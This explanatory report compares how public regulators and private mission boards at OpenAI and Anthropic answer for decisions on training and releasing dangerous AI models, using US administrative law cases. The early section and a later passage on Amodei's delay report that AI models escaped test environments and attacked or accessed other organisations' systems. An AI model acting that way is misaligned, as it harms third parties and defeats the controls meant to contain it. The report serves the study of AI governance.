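# Accountability of public regulators and private mission boards in decisions that risk catastrophe

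## Who decides, and what accountability means

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Scholars have studied it mostly in government, where ministers answer to parliaments and agencies answer to courts and auditors. It matters equally for private bodies whose choices can hurt people outside them, including the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A catastrophic-risk decision is one that could contribute to mass death or to irreversible harm on a similar scale, such as a decision to train, use or release a dangerous model.

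Two kinds of body oversee decisions that risk catastrophe. A public regulator is a government body that makes binding decisions under a statute, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. A mission board is a private board, committee or trust meant to hold a company to a stated public mission. Each claims to act for the public, but the law imposes far more duties on the regulator. It must give reasons, hear outsiders, open its records, keep out people with conflicts of interest and answer to courts. A mission board owes few of these duties unless its founding documents, a contract or a statute impose them.

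Anyone judging a regulator or mission board has to start by identifying the decision, the body that makes it and the people it endangers. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission, reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. The attack happened during testing, so the decisions that mattered were how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, how closely to watch it, and how soon to resume after a fault. A review of release decisions alone would have missed all three, and Hugging Face, which bore the harm, had no part in any of them.

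A release decision, the choice to make a model available outside the company, is more clearly defined. For example, OpenAI released Astra in autumn 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September that year, Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Managers at the operating company decided whether to offer the model, to whom and behind which safeguards, subject to a committee's right of approval. The decision endangered everyone who depends on a computer system that an attacker with Astra might break into, most of whom have never dealt with OpenAI.

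### Actor, forum, consequences

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability in the *European Law Journal* in 2007. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these parts must be present. A company that publishes a report is being open, but it isn't accountable if nobody has standing to question the report or act on it. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. A body that can veto a decision controls it, but may not have to answer to anyone for how it uses the veto.

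The definition fits at least two relationships in the Astra release. In one, the actors are OpenAI's managers and the forum is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit board that oversees the company. There is some evidence that this relationship works. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He also said that the company had not pushed back. So managers explain, the committee questions and judges, and a delay is a real consequence. However, the testimony came before Astra's release, and Not For Private Gain could find no public account of when or why the committee had used its powers.

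In the other relationship the SSC is the actor, and it is harder to say who its forum is. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, most of whose members also direct the company. Another possible forum is the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The endangered public therefore has a forum of a kind, which acts on the public's behalf but decides for itself when to act. The public cannot question the committee or impose anything on it directly.

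### Where a public regulator gets its power

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 and gave it licensing powers under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The President nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No one may lawfully operate a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence, so who makes that decision is a matter of public record before construction begins.

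An agency can do only what a statute allows, and general laws govern how it acts. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. In the European Union, the Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, gets its powers from the treaties and from regulations that the Parliament and the member states adopt, and EU courts can annul its decisions.

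A mission board gets its power from a corporate charter, a special class of shares, a trust deed or a contract. These private arrangements create rights for the parties to them. Congress has at least given people who live near a reactor the right to ask to be heard when the NRC considers a licence, but no certificate of incorporation gives a comparable right to a hospital whose systems might be compromised with a stolen AI model.

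### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh more than profit. Under Delaware law, as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out, the directors have to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. (A Form S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.)

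The difference between a public benefit corporation (PBC) and an ordinary corporation is plainest in a takeover. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above the company's value. A PBC's directors could have refused the offer after weighing the public interest.

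The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives directors room to act but leaves the people affected without a forum. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that PBC status makes it lawful for directors to balance public interests against stockholder value, but does not make them directly accountable to other stakeholders. Delaware law lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue over how directors strike that balance, but gives no such right to the public the company is chartered to benefit.

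No one outside the company sets the measure of success, either. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) groups the company's work under five aims of its own choosing, among them solving the technical problems of AI safety and spreading AI's benefits to everyone. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Past experience offers little guidance, because the listed PBCs so far, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI company and do not sell anything that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a further body to the PBC structure, and the two bodies work very differently.

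### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake at the time as 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. That stake would not be enough to control the company in an ordinary vote, but the Foundation has control through Class N, a special class of shares that only it holds.

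OpenAI recorded its new structure in an agreement with the California Attorney General, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under that agreement, Class N stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the Group's directors. The board can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain notes that this power is not exclusive. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or its material assets, or create new stock that votes on directors. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its board fills its own vacancies.

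That board has eleven members. Nine also sit on the Group's board, so the people who appoint the company's directors are mostly appointing themselves. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. Both attend the Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* calls this arrangement, with two independent voices out of eleven, the bare minimum under the California agreement. On the narrow question of accountability, the critics have the stronger argument, because a forum made up largely of the actors under review can hardly judge them.

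The SSC is the part of the structure that bears directly on releases. Christiano has joined it alongside Kolter. It belongs to the Foundation and not to the company, and it holds three powers:

- It oversees and reviews safety and security processes in the development and deployment of models.
- It has, by contract, an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.

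On safety and security, members of the SSC and the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. This holds OpenAI's directors to a stricter rule than Delaware law sets for PBCs in general, under which an Anthropic director voting on a dangerous model must balance safety against returns.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a question of safety and security, and OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle that. Not For Private Gain concludes that outsiders therefore do not know what approval rights the committee has in practice. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem. The agreement with California mentions halting a release but not a training run or an internal test, although the committee's oversight extends to development and the phrase "mitigation measures" may be wide enough to cover both. It is also unknown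 whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments.

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The California agreement does oblige the Group to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say on what is reasonable. The SSC also appoints no directors or managers. If the company ignored the SSC, the full Foundation board or a court would have to act.

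### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's mission board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), is further from the decisions. It has five seats, and its trustees hold a single share of a special class, Class T, which pays nothing and mainly gives them the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. In October 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

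The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By October 2026 the board had seven seats. A pseudonymous writer who had read the company's charter counted four elected by the trust, one of them vacant (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Ordinary stockholders elected two directors, and preferred stockholders, mainly investors, elected one.

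Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported, and the listing brought a new arrangement. Anthropic describes it in the filing as one in which Class T directors form a majority of the board. That is accurate, but the seats are not all alike. Ortutay, writing three days before the listing, gives the breakdown:

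| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust, alone |
| 3 | The other stockholders, among whom the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates; the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal |

The founders' majority comes from another special share, Class F, which they hold together through their own company. Ortutay expects them to control the nominating committee too. If the trust and the founders disagree, then, each can count on three seats, and neither can fill the seventh alone. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to put independent directors in charge of nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, and that the company has used the exemption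 to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust's formal control of the board thus helped give a founder a say over the trust's fourth director.

In the close reading *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) goes further, concluding that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. On this reading, they can overrule the trust with the employees' support, and the trust would be in charge only after most of the founders have gone.

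Nothing Anthropic has published gives the trustees formal power over whether a model is released. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those that concern AI's risks, and they receive advance notice of certain actions, such as, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic has called the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but the check is indirect. Gadinis points out that the trust cannot make the directors' everyday decisions or manage the company. If the trustees disagree with a decision, they have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority.

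One report, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, instead describes the trust as able to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. It appeared four days before the company filed its Form S-1. The report may be referring to a veto in the unpublished trust agreement, or it may be shorthand for what the trust can do through the directors it elects. The filing's summary supports the second reading, since it limits Class T's votes on stockholder matters to electing and removing directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee is made up of company directors, and the trust has no equivalent.

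OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but it belongs to a board with nearly the same members as the company's. Anthropic's trustees are independent of management and investors and have no financial stake in the outcome, but they have no say over releases. A judge who asked only whether each company has an independent safety body would answer "yes" for both and miss this difference.

### Public powers over frontier AI in December 2026

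The European Union has the strongest public powers over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on companies that supply these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to put a model on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. It is debatable how far the Commission's powers cover an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of internal testing.

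The United States has no agency that licenses AI models. In late September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that provided for 45 days of access to models before their release. A voluntary accord, which companies are free to leave, came the same day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most technical knowledge of any federal body. It evaluates frontier models but has no power to keep them off the market. Christiano is an adviser there, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

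Other American bodies can act on parts of an AI company's conduct. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, served OpenAI and Anthropic with formal demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices what Anthropic tells investors now that its shares trade publicly. Gadinis expects that pressure to bring out a good deal of information, partly because investors will keep asking questions.

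All of these bodies can question a company, and several can punish one. Apart from the power to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, they mainly investigate what has already happened. Frontier models need no government approval before release, unlike reactors, which the NRC must license before they operate. Approval to release a model comes from the company's managers and any mission board that oversees them.

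### The five duties, public and private

By default, the five duties bind the two kinds of body as follows.

| Duty | Public regulator | Private mission board |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | The APA requires federal agencies to explain their decisions; EU institutions must state reasons for their legal acts | No general duty to explain a particular decision; some reporting under state law or by agreement |
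| Hearing outsiders | Notice and comment on proposed rules; hearings in some licensing cases | No general duty; the board consults whom it chooses |
| Opening records | FOIA requests, subject to nine exemptions; a right of access to documents in the EU | No public right of access; securities law requires some disclosure from listed companies |
| Barring conflicts of interest | Federal criminal law bars officials from matters in which they have a financial interest | Company policies, charters and trust terms |
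| Answering to courts | Judicial review at the request of anyone with standing (the right to bring a case) | Suits by certain stockholders; supervision of charities by state attorneys general |

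## Must the decision come with reasons?

A US agency has to explain its decision at the time, and a court will judge the decision by that explanation alone. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market. Under the final plan, those shares would have become stock with a far higher book value than the managers had paid. The agency made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, saying that courts had long barred people in positions of trust from such trades.

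Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for a majority of four to three, found that the courts had not established the rule the agency relied on. The agency's lawyers offered a better argument: its long experience of reorganisations showed how much control managers have over the timing of a plan, and how easily they could abuse it. Frankfurter accepted that the agency might have been entitled to act on that ground, but he sent the case back because the agency had not based its decision on it.

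This rule does not apply to all public bodies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, by the legal scholar Kevin Stack, notes that judges uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can affirm a judgment a lower court reached for the wrong reasons. Stack thinks distrust of agency lawyers does not fully explain why courts treat agencies differently. Frankfurter's opinion suggests one explanation, which is that Congress entrusted the judgement to the agency, so neither its lawyers nor the judges may supply it afterwards. The same could be said of a mission board, whose founders entrusted it with a purpose, but *Chenery* does not apply to private bodies.

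### Four ways to fail

Forty years later, Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, set out what makes an explanation inadequate. In 1977 the US government had ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints (airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new administration, the agency withdrew the rule before it took effect. It explained that carmakers now planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that occupants could detach most of those belts and leave them that way. The agency could no longer predict that more people would be restrained, and it did not think such a doubtful benefit justified a cost of about $1 billion.

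All nine justices faulted the agency for not discussing airbags, which it could have required if detachable belts were the problem. Five of them also rejected its reasoning about the belts. An automatic belt stays fastened until someone detaches it, so evidence about manual belts, which people must fasten themselves, did not show that people would leave the automatic ones unused. The administrative law scholar Pierce (2026) describes the two defects as an alternative that the agency failed to consider and a finding of fact that the evidence contradicted. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented on the belts, argued that a newly elected administration may reasonably reassess costs and benefits.

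White's opinion lists four failings that normally make a rule "arbitrary" or "capricious", the words the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) uses for decisions that a court must set aside. They work as questions for any decision, public or private:

| Failing in *State Farm* | Question to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | Did the deciders weigh anything that their mandate excludes? | The statute, charter or contract that gives them the power |
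| It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | Which serious risk, group of people or obvious alternative is missing from the explanation? | A list of options that someone else has drawn up |
| Its explanation ran counter to the evidence before it | Does the explanation fit the test results and warnings the deciders had? | The underlying records |
| Its explanation was too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference in view | Could a competent expert have gone from these facts to this choice? | Independent experts |

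*Chenery* adds a question to put before the other four: did the deciders themselves give these reasons when they decided?

The standard is forgiving. A court will accept an imperfectly clear explanation if it can follow the agency's reasoning, and it does not judge whether the agency chose well. Bolinder (2026) argues that a decision that seems unwise should stand so long as the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the statute's purpose. This leaves a gap when the harm could be catastrophic, because an agency can accept a grave risk and still meet the standard by carefully explaining why. The test is still useful because it catches decisions that nobody thought through, which are fairly common.

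Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons, and the EU courts can annul an act whose reasons are inadequate.

### What private law asks of directors

Delaware law governs both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic. Under the business judgment rule, its courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A stockholder who sues has to overturn that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise the court lets the decision stand if it can attribute it to "any rational business purpose", a phrase from the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971). The directors need not have stated that purpose, so a court may supply a reason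 for a board's decision, which *Chenery* forbids it to do for an agency's.

The presumption has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study. The judges closely examined how the directors had reached their decision, much as a court reviewing an agency would. But those details came out only because a stockholder had sued, and Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for such carelessness.

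Directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs) get similar protection. When they balance profit against the public benefit, Delaware's statute treats them as having met their duties if the decision is informed and disinterested and at least one person of sound judgement would approve it. The last condition comes close to the fourth question in the table, but the statute doesn't require directors to publish the explanation an outsider would need to ask it.

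Two respectable arguments for giving directors this much discretion are that stockholders chose to invest and can usually sell, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess commercial gambles. Neither does much to justify that discretion to people who bear the risk of a dangerous model but never bought shares.

### Altman's dismissal and the two delays

The best-known decision by an AI mission board came with a single reason. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then controlled the whole company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their statement said that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were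 due to leave the board.

The statement passes the first question because the board could properly consider candour towards it. It does badly on the second because the directors did not discuss any alternative, such as a warning or a planned handover. It gave no examples, so outsiders could not try to answer the third. The lack of a specific charge probably hurt the directors as well, because it gave staff and investors little reason to take their side.

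The board that replaced them commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of it but not the underlying findings. According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Two months later Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, finally gave examples in a podcast interview, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Under *Chenery* a court would have had to ignore her examples, because they came from one former member six months after the dismissal.

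Outsiders know even less about the decisions of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Nobody has published its reasons for the two delays that Zico Kolter described in court, so none of the four questions can be applied to them. The committee may have seen a worrying result in a test for biological weapons, or it may have been waiting for a late document. Not For Private Gain has urged OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to disclose when and how the committee used its powers. It has also urged the company to release the written consent in which the nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority.

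Some detail has to stay secret, since a full account of a failed safeguard could guide an attacker. The committee could leave out that detail and still disclose that a model's safeguards against misuse in biology had not yet passed testing. An attacker would learn very little from that.

The committee's decisions to release a model also matter more than its delays, because a release puts strangers at risk. An agency would have to defend the licences it granted as well as those it refused. A duty to explain only the delays would leave out the decisions most likely to do harm.

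### What companies explain by choice

AI companies nonetheless publish a good deal about their models. The main document is the system card, which accompanies a model and reports the tests the developer ran, the dangerous abilities it found and the safeguards it added. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that it had not established whether the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but that it could not rule this out and so applied the stricter protections. A court would readily accept that explanation, because Anthropic identified the standard, admitted the uncertainty and connected both to its choice.

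A safety framework, by contrast, commits the company to a standard before any particular decision comes up. Frankfurter held the Securities and Exchange Commission to the standards it had invoked, and outsiders can do the same to an AI company. The coalition Not For Private Gain did so with OpenAI in September 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, on the understanding that the company will update the document before any model reaches that level. Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, but the coalition concluded that the company was improvising protections it had promised to settle in advance. Outsiders could spot the lapse only because OpenAI had published the framework.

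A company can also drop or weaken its voluntary practices. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. The coalition found it weaker than the older framework in several places. For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" obtain outside input. Agencies change their policies too, but under *State Farm* an agency that reverses itself must give a reasoned analysis of the change.

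### Amodei's six-week delay, tested

Anthropic's explanation for a recent delay can be tested against these questions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary steps. One was to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted the key paragraph on the forum LessWrong. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model weights (the files that make up a trained model). No incident had prompted the delay.

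The explanation does fairly well on the *Chenery* question. Amodei published it on 30 November, while the delay was under way, without waiting for a critic to force him to. But "we recently decided" leaves open whether managers, the board or anyone from the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part, so it is unclear whose reasons these are.

It also passes the first of White's tests, though that test is hard to fail at Anthropic, because a PBC's directors may balance interests that cover nearly everything a company might mention. The test would matter more under OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety and security, where a stated worry about losing ground to a competitor could be an improper factor.

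The announcement addresses some important aspects of the problem but not others. Amodei does discuss the competitive disadvantage of a delay, noting that the leading US companies are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. But he does not explain in the paragraph why six weeks is the right length, or what other measures Anthropic considered. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, made the kind of comparison a regulator would have to make. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If kept up throughout the period of rapid progress,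 that wait would postpone two later milestones by about two and four weeks. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. They also measure how much progress slows, whereas Amodei's main stated aim was to gain time for security and alignment work. Still, a reader of the announcement cannot tell whether Anthropic compared its options in this way.

The third test, fit with the evidence, cannot be run because Amodei does not define the higher standard or describe how far short Anthropic fell. Not For Private Gain records that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic's after running by accident outside an isolated test environment. That doesn't contradict the statement that no incident caused the delay, but outsiders cannot check the statement. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic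 had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another answered that someone inside would expose such a public deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised the wider problem in September, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc slowdowns.

The explanation is plausible, which is all the fourth test requires. Security work takes time, and Anthropic backed its claim by reassigning staff. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work that advances its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei also promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*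 (2026).

January's decision will matter more than November's, since that is when Anthropic must judge whether it meets its own undefined standard. It has no general duty to explain that judgement, and companies tend to explain the decisions that flatter them. When Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October, his examples included holding back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). He asks more of government. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he proposes that officials should be able to block dangerous training and releases, but only through a defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". It would be fair to hold companies to the same rule.

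### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

Psychologists have tested whether people judge differently when they know they will have to justify their judgement to someone. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock gave participants the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Participants who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling participants before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict prevented this error, but telling them afterwards did not help.

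Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found in their review of the field, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), that accountability helps only under particular conditions. People think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares more about how they reached the decision than about the result. People who know what the audience wants move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending the choice. Accountability can even make some errors worse. People who must justify a prediction rely more on irrelevant details, perhaps because ignoring information is awkward to defend.

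Court review of agencies meets these conditions fairly well, as the law professor Mark Seidenfeld argued in 2002. Officials know from the start that a judge may read their explanation. They seldom know which judge it will be, and the judge is supposed to review their reasoning rather than the merits of the policy. Mission boards meet the conditions less well, because they mostly explain themselves afterwards, if at all, to audiences whose wishes are easy to guess, such as investors who want growth or campaigners who want delay. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that this should improve the presentation of decisions more than the decisions themselves. However, most of the experiments involved students making small judgements alone, and nobody has run an equivalent experiment on a committee deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

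A sceptic will reply that officials decide first and write the reasons later. Justice Hugo Black made a similar complaint in his *Chenery* dissent, saying the Court was merely requiring the agency "to use more words". He was partly right. On remand the agency ruled against the managers again, this time relying on its own experience and the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld that decision in an opinion by Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent. After *State Farm*, however, the outcome did change. The Department of Transportation reconsidered and in 1984 issued a new rule phasing in passive restraints unless enough states passed seatbelt laws.

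Matthew Stephenson, a law professor at Harvard, offered a defence of requiring reasons in 2006 that holds even if the sceptic is right about the order of events. In his argument, an agency knows how much good a rule would do and a judge doesn't. A thorough explanation takes staff time and delays the rule, so the agency will write one for a rule it values highly and drop a rule it cares little about. The judge can therefore infer from a thorough explanation that the agency values the rule, even when the court can't assess the science. Requiring such explanations also stops some worthwhile rules, and the argument depends on the agency's priorities roughly matching the public's.

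The argument is weaker for AI companies because of that last assumption. A company that expects a model to earn billions will gladly pay for a long safety document, so the document shows how much the company wants the release but little about whether the release is safe. Length is also a poor signal when a company's own models can draft hundreds of pages. Expensive tests that outsiders can repeat are harder to fake, and so is a real delay. Amodei made the point himself when he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much Anthropic gave up, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

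## Are outsiders heard before the decision?

For most rules, US law requires an agency to publish a draft, invite objections and answer them before it decides, because reasons published with a decision come too late for outsiders to change it. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets out this procedure, called notice and comment. Neither US nor EU law requires an AI company to do the same when it rewrites its safety framework.

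### Notice and comment, step by step

| Step | What the agency does | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Publishes the draft rule, or a description of the issues, in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal | Months or years of drafting; for significant rules, up to 90 days of White House review |
| Comment period | Accepts written data, views and arguments from anyone | 30 to 60 days; a 1993 executive order asks for at least 60 in most cases |
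| Answers | Considers the comments and responds to the significant ones | Several months to more than a year |
| Final rule | Publishes the rule with a statement of its basis and purpose | For significant rules, another White House review |
| Delay before effect | Waits, so that people can prepare | At least 30 days; 60 for major rules, mostly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year |

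The text of section 553 in the U.S. Code (2014) requires agencies to consider comments but not to answer them. Courts added a duty to answer significant comments, meaning those that, if correct, would require the agency to change the rule or rethink its reasoning. An agency that ignores one will probably fail the *State Farm* test. Courts also expect the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the draft, so an agency cannot propose something harmless and then adopt something quite different without a new round of comment.

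In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules at four agencies and found that they took about four years on average from the start of drafting to publication. The slowest took nearly 14 years.

### Rules and licences

Section 553 covers rules, which set terms for a whole class of future cases. The APA treats a licence for a particular reactor as an adjudication, a process closer to a trial. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interest the licence may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing. The NRC has traditionally required people to apply within 60 days of its notice, show how the reactor could harm them, and raise at least one specific dispute supported by some evidence. For reactor licences, it has presumed that people living within about 50 miles could suffer harm. Those it admits as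 parties can submit evidence and get a ruling on their objection. Others may make a statement, but it doesn't count as evidence.

A release decision resembles a licence because it concerns one model, with its particular test results and safeguards, while a safety framework resembles a rule because it sets requirements for any future model. Nuclear regulators have long used rules to settle disputes that kept coming up in licensing. In the 1970s they settled the environmental effects of processing and storing reactor fuel in a single rule, so that opponents could not reargue the issue at every plant. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that judges could not demand more procedure for such a rule than section 553 requires.

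### How often agencies skip comment

Section 553 lets agencies issue guidance and statements of policy without asking for public comment. It also exempts rules about military or foreign affairs functions (Congressional Research Service, 2016), and a government might invoke that exemption for some rules on AI. The most disputed exception is "good cause". To use it, an agency must by statute find that comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and explain that finding in the rule itself (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025).

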